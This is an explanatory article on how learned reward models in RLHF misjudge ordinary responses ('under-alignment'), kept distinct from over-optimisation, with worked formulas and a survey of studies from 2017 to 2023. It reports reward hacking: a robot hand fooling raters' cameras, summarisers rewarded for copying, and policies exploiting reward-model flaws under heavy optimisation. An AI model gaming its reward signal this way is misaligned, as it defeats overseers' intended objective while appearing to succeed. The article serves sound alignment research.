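# Proxy under-alignment: when a learned reward model misses the intended objective on familiar data

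## What a reward model is and what under-alignment means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers fit it to human judgements about which of two responses is better, so that better responses should get higher rewards. They then train other AI systems to produce responses with higher rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the present form of the method. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe for language models in 2022.

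A reward model's score is a proxy for the intended objective, r*, which is whatever the designers want a response to achieve. Nobody can observe r* directly. Proxy under-alignment, or under-alignment for short, means that the reward model scores ordinary responses to ordinary prompts wrongly, even though its training data contained that kind of example and no other model has yet been trained against its scores. The term is not established, and papers on the subject use several others. In over-optimisation, a separate failure with a large literature, the reward model departs from r* in unusual cases that come to light only after another model has trained hard against its scores.

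### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF usually starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers first sample two responses to the same prompt, show both to a human rater and record which one the rater judged better. Each record is a preference pair, with a chosen response and a rejected one. The mix of prompts and responses in these pairs is the training distribution. Casper and colleagues write the collection of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on the human H, the examples x and random noise ε. They assume the human's desires follow a reward function, but add that the real process departs from this picture in several ways.

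Next, developers train the reward model. They usually start from the instruction-tuned language model itself, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number, then train the network until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones.

Finally, they train the policy, the model that writes the responses. The policy answers a stream of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The standard objective also charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

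average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability under the starting model. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises movement. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of every response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula is useful for seeing how a scoring error affects behaviour.

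Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from an unchanged model and keep the one with the highest reward score. The larger n is, the more the choice of response depends on the reward model.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward model because every response the policy writes needs a score, there are far more responses than raters could read, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. Training the reward model on human comparisons is an easy way around both problems, because people can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to write a good one. They also find comparing easier than grading. In Zhao's example, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still confidently pick the safer of two answers.

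### From comparisons to a score

The bridge from "A beat B" to a number is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and says that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as p = exp(r), divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

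Equal scores give a probability of one half. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to one.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For a single pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model assigns an 82% probability to a rater choosing A. If the rater did choose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the rater chose B, the model has misordered the pair and the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70, which is more than eight times as large. The misordered pair also produces a larger update to the network's parameters, because the slope of the loss is 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the correctly ordered pair.

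The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Zhao points out, this means that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and a higher score on one prompt than on another does not show that the first answer was better. The training data constrain comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so those comparisons are the natural thing to test.

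The fitting procedure does not require human values to be a single number. Zhao treats the formula as a local approximation to a messy process, in which labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, instructions and real disagreement between raters. The approximation is useful because it gives a simple loss.

### Ranking accuracy and under-alignment

To test a reward model, researchers set aside some preference pairs before training and score both responses in each. Ranking accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score:

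ranking accuracy = (held-out pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / (all held-out pairs)

Random guessing scores 50%. The measure ignores the size of the difference, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5.

Under-alignment needs a definition in terms of r*, since r* is what the designers care about. Draw a prompt x from the training distribution, along with two responses A and B that r* does not rate as equal. Then

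U = P( r and r* put A and B in opposite orders ),

or, in symbols, the probability that (r(x,A) − r(x,B)) × (r*(x,A) − r*(x,B)) is negative. A perfect stand-in has U = 0, and a useless one has U = 0.5. A reward model is under-aligned when U is substantial. There is no agreed threshold, and how much disagreement is tolerable depends on what the reward model is for.

Ranking accuracy measures agreement with held-out labels, and the raters who produce those labels make mistakes, so one minus the ranking accuracy can differ from U. Suppose the labels match r* on 80% of pairs. A reward model that reproduces every label, mistakes included, has a ranking accuracy of 100% and a U of 20%. A second reward model orders 90% of pairs as r* does, and its errors are independent of the raters' errors. It agrees with the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02),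 for a ranking accuracy of 74%. Its U is 10%, half that of the first model, but its ranking accuracy is 26 points lower.

Those figures are invented, and real errors are only partly shared, but the difficulty is general. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that some theoretical work on imperfect reward models assumes access to the true reward function, which RLHF does not provide, and that the common practice is to compute accuracy on a fixed preference dataset. Ranking accuracy is usually the best available evidence about U, but errors in the labels distort it.

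### Three gaps between the objective and the policy

Things can go wrong at three points between r* and a finished policy, and most of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

The labelling gap is the difference between the intended objective and the human labels. Casper and colleagues describe it as the difference between what people approve of and what is actually desirable. They recount an experiment in which a simulated robotic hand was meant to learn to grasp an object from raters' judgments of two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike in the renderings. A reward model that predicted those raters' judgments perfectly would still have been wrong about grasping.

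The fitting gap lies between the labels and the reward model. Even honest, careful labels do not fully specify what raters value. Zhao imagines two answers to a medical question, one cautious and one shorter but missing a critical caveat, and the rater picks the cautious one. That label does not show how much the rater valued caution, how much extra length they would accept for it, or which of two long answers they would choose. The network has to infer a scoring rule from many such choices, and noise, thin data and superficial cues can all lead it to infer the wrong one.

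The shift gap is between the training distribution and the responses that the optimised policy writes. Training changes the policy, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything raters compared. Zhao similarly defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the distribution that produced the comparisons and how well it does so on the optimised policy's distribution. In experiments, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to push it towards high scores without real quality.

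Under-alignment consists of the labelling gap and the fitting gap together. Over-optimisation exploits the shift gap, when developers train the policy so hard on the reward model that the score keeps rising while the intended objective falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treating its scores as the truth. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, stresses the whole run, in which the true objective first gets better and then gets worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for the regime in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. Both definitions assume that some optimisation has taken place, which under-alignment does not require.

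Some reward model failures come from ordinary distribution shift rather than under-alignment or over-optimisation. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, trained a reward model on safety labels that left out certain categories of harm. The model gave a high score, 3.91, to a response in an omitted category that explained how to dump toxic chemicals without getting caught. The shift came from the prompt, whose topic was missing from the training data. No policy had trained against the scores, so this was not over-optimisation. Anyone measuring under-alignment has to keep such cases out of the test set, or at least count them separately.

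### Two flawed reward models

An invented example shows how differently the two main failures behave.

Model 1 orders 60 of every 100 familiar pairs as r* does, so in best-of-2 sampling it selects the better response 60 times in 100. Random choice would select it 50 times and a perfect reward model 100 times, so Model 1 delivers 10 of the 50 available improvements. The gain is small from the first step of optimization, and optimizing less does not fix this because the errors occur on familiar pairs. Drawing more samples helps somewhat if the errors are random, but if they are systematic (say, longer answers always score higher), it mostly produces longer answers.

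Model 2 orders 95 of every 100 familiar pairs correctly. Best-of-2 with Model 2 delivers 45 of the 50 available improvements. It has one nasty flaw, though: it gives its highest score to a type of bad response that the unchanged language model writes once in 1,000 samples. Whenever that type turns up among the n candidates, it wins. The chance of this is 1 − 0.999^n:

| Samples drawn (n) | Chance that best-of-n selects the bad type |
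|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Model 2 is an excellent reward model at n = 4, but at n = 10,000 it selects bad responses. The model is the same in the top and bottom rows, and only the selection pressure differs.

In reinforcement learning, β controls how much the same flaw affects the policy. Suppose every other response has the same score and the bad type scores 3 points more. By the exp(r/β) rule, the ideal policy at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the bad type by exp(3), about 20, and produces it roughly 2% of the time. At β = 0.3, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the policy produces the bad type 96% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model rises from 0.04 to 6.4. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that as the penalty on moving away from the starting model shrinks,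 the influence of an imperfect reward on the outcome grows exponentially.

The same rule shows how Model 1 affects a policy. If two familiar responses start out equally likely and Model 1 scores the worse one 1 point higher, the ideal policy at β = 1 writes the worse response 2.7 times as often as the better one. Model 1 favours the worse response in 40 of every 100 pairs, and the damage depends on the size of the scoring error and on how much worse that response really is.

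Measuring ranking accuracy easily reveals Model 1's flaw. A test on 100 held-out pairs with sound labels would give something near 60%, and sampling error of about five points either way could not account for the gap from 95%. The same test would barely register Model 2's flaw, because the bad type appears in about 2 of every 1,000 pairs and so can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Those two pairs still count towards U, since the bad type occurs on the training distribution, but they are too few to matter until something makes the bad type more common.

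So high ranking accuracy is good evidence against the first problem but very little evidence against the second. A reward model can easily have both, since low accuracy on familiar pairs doesn't prevent it from giving a rare type of response a score that is far too high.

### Overfitting, and the words papers use

Overfitting is a separate problem. A reward model overfits when it memorises particular training examples, so its accuracy is high on the pairs it trained on but low on new pairs of the same kind, say 98% against 65%. Lambert notes that the most common practice is to go through the preference data only once to avoid this.

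Overfitting can cause under-alignment, because U is defined on new draws from the training distribution, not on the stored examples. But a reward model can be under-aligned without overfitting. One with 66% accuracy on its training pairs and 65% on fresh ones has not overfitted, yet it is about as under-aligned as the one that memorised. Comparing the two accuracies can reveal memorisation, but not a network too weak to fit the preferences or raters whose labels don't reflect the intended objective. A reward model that has learned the raters' mistakes will have high accuracy on both sets.

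Lambert similarly distinguishes overfitting, where training and test accuracy measure the same task on different data, from over-optimisation, where the policy does get better at earning the reward but the reward no longer tracks the goal. He also lists possible sources of failure in RLHF, including approximation error (the reward model cannot fit the preferences), estimation error (the reward model overfits during training) and optimisation error in training the policy. He considers it an open research question which of them produces the faults seen in chat models.

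Papers use different terms for under-alignment, which makes the literature harder to search. They may call it reward misspecification, misgeneralisation, reward error or simply low accuracy, none of which means quite the same thing. "Misspecification" is the most ambiguous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses it for wrong assumptions about how people give feedback, such as assuming that a rater is only judging the answer shown when they are trying to teach the system. "Misgeneralisation" usually suggests a failure on new inputs, which can be unseen pairs of a familiar kind or the strange output of an optimised policy. "Low accuracy" is more concrete, but it refers to the labels, not to r*. Liu and colleagues use "misalignment" and describe an imperfect proxy, which they attribute to annotation noise, bias and limited coverage. This explanation covers the labelling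 gap and the fitting gap as well as unfamiliar prompts.

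## 2017 to 2023: first tests of reward models against human judgements

Nobody can observe r*, so researchers had to check reward models against something else. Between 2017 and 2023 they used a video game's own score, their own judgements, the judgements of people who had labelled none of the training data and, most often, comparisons held back from training. The reward models in the six studies below ranged from a two-layer network to language models with billions of parameters. The figures describe those models, not current ones, though the way of measuring has remained in use.

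### Games with a known score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them access to the score. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair. They could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the researchers dropped the pair. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The researchers trained a reward model on the contractors' choices while training a policy on the reward model's output.

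These tasks came with reward functions, so the researchers knew r*, which nobody training a chatbot does. They used it to build a synthetic labeller, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and repeated the training with it in place of the contractors. The network and the training algorithm stayed the same, so a difference between the two runs should come from the labels, which in effect made the comparison a test of the labelling gap.

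Human labels were modestly less effective than synthetic ones. On the robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, they were between half as efficient and equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched a run with 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the shortfall came from labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors within a single run, and uneven bursts of labelling that left too many labels on similar situations. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow.

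On two tasks, human labels led to better policies than feedback based on the true reward did. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which a robot called Ant stood upright, and the policy trained on their labels earned more true reward than the one trained on synthetic labels. In Enduro, a driving game, people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the policy trained on their labels beat one trained directly on the score with a similar algorithm. Labels that differ from r* on individual pairs can therefore still produce a better policy as measured by r*, because they give the policy something to learn from before it succeeds. This was an early sign that U and the quality of the trained policy are different quantities.

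The evidence is limited because each result from human feedback came from a single run, while the results from synthetic feedback were averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One of the researchers also supplied the human labels for two of the robot tasks.

Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons for each reward model and used them to tune the penalty against memorisation, adjusting it until the loss on held-out pairs was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They published neither a ranking accuracy nor a rate of agreement between contractors, and instead checked how well the finished policy played.

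The formula accounts for human error by including a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random. The predicted probability of any choice can then never exceed 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, however far apart the scores are. If the reward model scores one clip 10 points above the other and the contractor presses the wrong key, the loss is about 10 under the plain Bradley-Terry formula but about 3 with the 10% allowance. One slip on an obvious pair therefore distorts the scores far less.

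### Summarisers that learned to copy

Unlike the earlier tasks, language tasks have no known score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a story cheerfully, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the raters, whom these papers usually call labellers. The labellers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two, so the loss had to cover four options. The reward model's probability that a labeller picks text b is exp(r(b)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four texts, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two.

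The first experiment used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of human labellers, and it always chose the most positive text. After 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a policy trained on the learned reward scored nearly as well on the classifier as a policy trained on the classifier directly. A reward model could evidently learn a complicated rule from comparisons when the labels contained no errors.

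Real human labels contained a lot of noise. Ziegler and colleagues took 100 of the queries that five labellers had answered, and two of the paper's authors also labelled each one. With four options, two people picking at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Who chose the same text as best | Cheerful continuation | Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
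| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |

(The paper's main text attaches the 38% and 46% to authors and labellers instead. On either reading, labellers matched the authors much less often than the authors matched each other.)

Summarisation policies trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. A majority of three labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summary for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But labellers preferred a baseline that copies the first three sentences, with no learning, to the policies' summaries by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

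Copying made the summaries more accurate. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying policy made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news ones. A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries did so in 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalise copying, so copying was roughly what the instructions rewarded.

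Ziegler and colleagues thought this was only part of the explanation, since it does not account for why labellers preferred copied text to decent human summaries. They also suggested that labellers were taking a shortcut. Checking a paraphrase requires reading the post and thinking about it, whereas a copied sentence only has to be found in the post, so a labeller who mainly looks for copying can work quickly. The reward model then learns to score copied sentences highly, and the policy copies more of them. This was hard to stop because the researchers were collecting labels continuously during training. By the time they identified a careless labeller, they had already trained the reward model on some of that person's choices.

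It is unclear whether the reward model learned anything subtler. The trained policy copied the first three words of 28% of all Reddit posts, but only 0.2% of posts that began with a greeting or similar filler. The untrained language model also avoided copying those openings, so the reward model may not have caused this difference.

Held-out accuracy could not have exposed the problem, because the held-out labels reflected the same preference for copying. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the labellers who had trained it, and this also applies to evaluating a reward model.

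### Agreement and accuracy measured together

Largely the same people at OpenAI fixed this problem a year later. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected labels in large batches so that they had time to inspect them. They trained each labeller on examples with known answers, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, ran a shared chat room for questions and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which made it hard to judge a summary just by matching its sentences to the post.

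On Reddit posts, Ziegler's labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly with their own labellers. The two studies set different length limits, which may explain some of the reversal. On news articles, Stiennon's labellers still preferred the first three sentences, and the researchers read the comments to find out why. Of 20 cases with a strong preference for copying, 13 had a reference summary that left out a key point and 10 had one that added information absent from the article. Poor reference summaries therefore explain part of the 2019 result on news.

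Stiennon and colleagues defined the goal as summaries that are as good as possible by their own judgement. Their judgement is therefore the closest available approximation to r*, and the rate at which labellers agreed with them is a rough measure of the labelling gap. On pairs of summaries from a small supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time.

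These are low numbers for people who had worked hard on a shared standard. One comparison that split the labellers shows why. A Reddit user was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary included a doubt she had not expressed, about whether to try on dresses at all, but covered her other worries. The other was entirely accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

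Taste explained only part of the disagreement. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. They may have pointed out things the others had missed, or just talked each other into agreeing, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two. The most common answer among three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most pairs, because they preferred more pairs to cleaner labels. Throwing out low-confidence labels or the less reliable labellers did not improve the reward model's accuracy.

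Researchers could interpret a reward model's accuracy once they knew how often labellers agreed with each other. The table gives the share of summary pairs on which each reward model agreed with a labeller, next to the share on which two labellers agreed. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, which makes these comparisons harder than average.

| Source of both summaries | Two labellers | 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a labeller | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model and a labeller |
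|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised model, Reddit | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| Large supervised model, Reddit | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Large model after RLHF, Reddit | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% |
| Large supervised model, news | 66.9% | 62.4% | 66.5% |

The larger reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have, even on news articles, although its training comparisons all came from Reddit. Simple rules did far worse. On the small supervised model's summaries, choosing the longer summary matched a labeller's choice 54% of the time, and choosing the one that scored higher on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, matched it 58% of the time.

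The third row shows that the larger reward model's accuracy fell to 62% after RLHF, when both summaries in a pair tend to be good. Agreement between labellers fell by a similar amount, so most of the drop probably came from harder pairs. The labellers' figure has an error of about 6 points, so this comparison is rough. The lower accuracy is a problem for anyone using a reward model to improve an already good policy, because that involves comparing pairs like these.

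Matching a single labeller is a modest standard. On the small supervised model's summaries, the larger reward model and an individual labeller each agreed with a researcher 78% of the time, while a panel of at least three labellers did so 84% of the time. The errors on these figures are 2 to 4 points, but the gap suggests that the human judgements contained signal the reward model had not captured.

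The same data also give a lower limit on under-alignment that doesn't depend on any label being correct. The two reward models were trained on the same human comparisons, yet they agreed on only 78.8% of pairs of summaries from the small supervised model. On the other 21.2% they chose opposite summaries, so whatever the intended objective r* is, one of them was wrong each time, unless r* rates the two summaries as equal. Their values of U therefore add up to at least 21.2% and average at least 10.6%. On pairs from the policy trained with RLHF, the same reasoning gives an average of at least 14.3%.

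### More data, larger networks

Stiennon and colleagues also varied the size of their reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and the number of training comparisons, from 8,000 to 64,000. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

They doubled the data three times, for a gain of roughly 3 points, and the size of the network about six times, for a gain of roughly 11. Most of the improvement came from larger networks. To gain another 10 points from data alone at the same rate, they would have needed about nine more doublings, or roughly 35 million comparisons, and the existing set had already taken thousands of hours of labelling. The trend could hardly have continued that far anyway, because noisy labels limit the accuracy any model can reach. Still, the slow gains from data explain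 why nobody expected to remove the remaining errors just by hiring more labellers.

### Edited summaries

An average over random pairs cannot show what kind of mistake a reward model makes, so Stiennon and colleagues built special test sets. They asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then showed the original and edited versions to other labellers without saying which was which. These labellers preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time. The larger reward model preferred it 83.7% of the time, which seems close to human performance. These figures come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those in the main text.

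Dividing the edits by length changes the picture:

| Effect of the edit | Labellers prefer the edit | Larger reward model prefers the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model did as well as the labellers on edits that lengthened the summary, but scored 10 points lower on edits that shortened it, because it had a preference for length that the labellers did not fully share. This gap has little effect on the overall figure because about three quarters of the edits lengthened the summary, a proportion implied by the averages. With equal numbers of each kind of edit, the reward model would have scored 77.6% and the labellers 82.4%.

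This is a very ordinary case of under-alignment. The reward model made a systematic error on ordinary summaries of Reddit posts with small human edits, even though no policy had been optimized to exploit the weakness. It would reward a policy for extra words from the first step of training.

Artificial changes produced more mixed results. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But when it compared a post's title with the same title written twice, it scored the single title higher only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The smaller model scored the summary with the added question higher about two times in three.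 Most posts in the dataset were about relationships or relationship advice, so a closing question would often have been a sign of a good summary in training. The larger model scored the unaltered summary higher 75% of the time.

The same study contains a well-known early demonstration of over-optimisation, but the errors on edited summaries arose without it.

### New users and new labellers

Earlier held-out tests had mostly used new texts judged by the same people who had labelled the training data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended these tests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. They selected 40 contractors with a screening test and trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, most of them for open-ended tasks such as writing a story or brainstorming. The contractors ranked several answers to each prompt.

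The researchers split the data by user, so that nobody who had written a training prompt also appeared in the test set. One customer may send hundreds of near-identical prompts (the researchers capped each customer at 200). If some of these were used for training and others for testing, a model could score well on the test by memorizing that customer's prompts.

They also recruited labellers who had produced none of the training data, which tests whether the reward model has learned one group's taste. Suppose the original 40 labellers all like answers in bullet points, and most other people don't. A reward model that has learned to favour bullet points will do well on new pairs, and on prompts from new users, as long as the same 40 people supply the labels. Only new labellers who don't share that taste can reveal the problem, and they might share it if the same company recruits and instructs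 both groups.

The new labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. This is good evidence that the procedure had not simply fitted the preferences of the training labellers. It is weaker evidence about the reward model, for two reasons. The new labellers were judging the finished policy, so the result also reflects the fine-tuning on human-written answers that came before RLHF. GPT-3 was also a weak baseline. The largest InstructGPT model beat the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and when one answer follows the instruction and the other ignores it, people with different tastes will choose the same one. Differences in taste matter when both answers are good, and a reward model then has to make finer distinctions.

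Ouyang and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary. They also acknowledged that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values more broadly.

### Calibration, and two goals in one score

Calibration measures whether a reward model's confidence in its choices matches how often people agree with them, which ranking accuracy does not measure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 1.39 corresponds to an 80% probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Researchers can test calibration at this level by taking all the held-out pairs on which the model gives one response about an 80% chance of winning and counting how often people chose that response. The model is well calibrated at this level if they chose it 80 times in 100, and overconfident if they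 chose it only 65 times.

A reward model's calibration can change drastically without any change in its ranking accuracy. Multiplying all its scores by ten, for example, keeps every pair in the same order but turns an 80% prediction into a 99.9999% one. This matters in practice because multiplying r by ten in the exp(r/β) rule is the same as dividing β by ten. An overconfident reward model therefore moves the policy further from its starting point than the labels justify, even if it ranks responses as well as a calibrated one. Conversely, a reward model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing easy pairs from hard ones, as when it gives the favoured response a 70% chance on every pair and is right on 70% of them.

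*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study, included calibration among its side analyses. The main work introduced two complications that the summarisation studies had avoided. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses in one part of the data. In another part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and chose the more harmless response.

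A reward model trained on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data has to combine two goals in a single score. A flat refusal may be right in the harmlessness data but wrong in the helpfulness data, so the model's scores must reflect which standard applies to each prompt. One accuracy figure for the combined data can hide the fact that a model does well on one goal at the expense of the other, so it makes sense to test each goal separately.

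Bai and colleagues also updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. This keeps the training distribution close to what the policy currently writes, which narrows the gap caused by distribution shift, but it also keeps changing the test. As the policy gets better, more of the new pairs consist of two good responses, and the summarisation results suggest that both people and reward models will agree less on those. A reward model's measured accuracy could then fall from one month to the next even if the model was improving. To tell a worse model from harder test pairs, developers need to keep an old test set and run every new reward model on it.

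### Clear wins and near ties

Meta addressed the same difficulty by having labellers rate how much better the preferred response was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the developers held out 1,000 examples from each batch of new annotations as a test set and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Both reward models were more accurate on pairs where labellers rated one response as clearly better than on pairs they rated as similar. When labellers can hardly see a difference, their label is close to random, so a reward model can disagree with it without having missed the intended objective.

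The breakdown matters because a single accuracy figure depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the reward model. Take an invented model that is right on 85% of clear pairs and 55% of near ties:

| Share of clear pairs in the test set | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 61% |

The reward model is the same in every row, so accuracies from different studies can't be compared unless the pairs were equally difficult, and they rarely were. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, had their labellers record confidence on a nine-point scale. When choosing between reward models, the researchers used only labels confident enough that they expected to agree with 80% of them. This is a sensible way to choose a reward model, but it gives higher accuracies than a random sample of labels would.

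Meta's developers argued that a reward model's accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy. They have a good case, because ranking a poor answer above an excellent one does more harm than misordering two answers of nearly equal quality. U, as defined earlier, counts both errors equally, so their argument amounts to weighting each error by the harm it does. The case is weaker late in training, when most of the policy's outputs are good and few pairs differ clearly in quality.

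Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each did best on Meta's own test set for that goal. The developers expected this, noting that their models had been trained on Meta's data and the competing models had not. This result shows how much a reward model benefits from familiar data, but not that Meta's models were better at measuring helpfulness or safety than the others.

By 2023, developers checked a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, and they had come to expect a result close to the rate at which people agree with each other. The best published support for that expectation came from short summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, judged by labellers whom the researchers had trained closely. Developers also believed that higher accuracy was worth pursuing. *Llama 2* describes reward-model accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the final performance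 of the chat model, and claims that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model.

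## 2022 to 2025: how under-alignment was told apart from over-optimisation

A policy can turn out badly because its reward model misjudged ordinary responses from the start, or because the reward model became unreliable only when the policy was trained hard against it. The bad result alone is not enough to tell which happened. Researchers at OpenAI noticed the second problem in 2020 and measured it carefully in 2022. Over the next three years, several groups worked out how to distinguish it from the first.

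### Early signs of over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different penalty on KL divergence, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less and less, until its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

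They also tried best-of-n sampling with their reward models and with ROUGE, a word-overlap score. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE was also the worse proxy on familiar data, where it predicted labellers' choices between ordinary pairs less well than the reward models did.

Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect without collecting new labels at every step. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The "train" model supplied the reward for the policy, and the "test" model only scored the results. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the test model's scores were lower. According to Lambert, gains in the train score stopped carrying over to the test score at about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

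This comparison can detect over-optimisation but is nearly useless for detecting under-alignment. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so both reward models would learn any taste the crowdworkers shared, and would agree however far that taste was from r*. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' failures may be correlated. They also found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so both models could have learned many of the same errors.

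They therefore had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training. The policies improved a lot, but by less than the reward model's scores implied. Distribution shift accounted for a significant part of the shortfall.

The same study found that the reward score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This is expected early in training, because doubling a small change to the policy about doubles the reward gain but quadruples the KL divergence. The formulas below therefore use the square root of KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved.

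### The gold reward model experiment

Seeing over-optimisation clearly requires knowing the true quality of thousands of responses at many stages of training, which is very expensive with human raters. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model and treating its scores as the truth.

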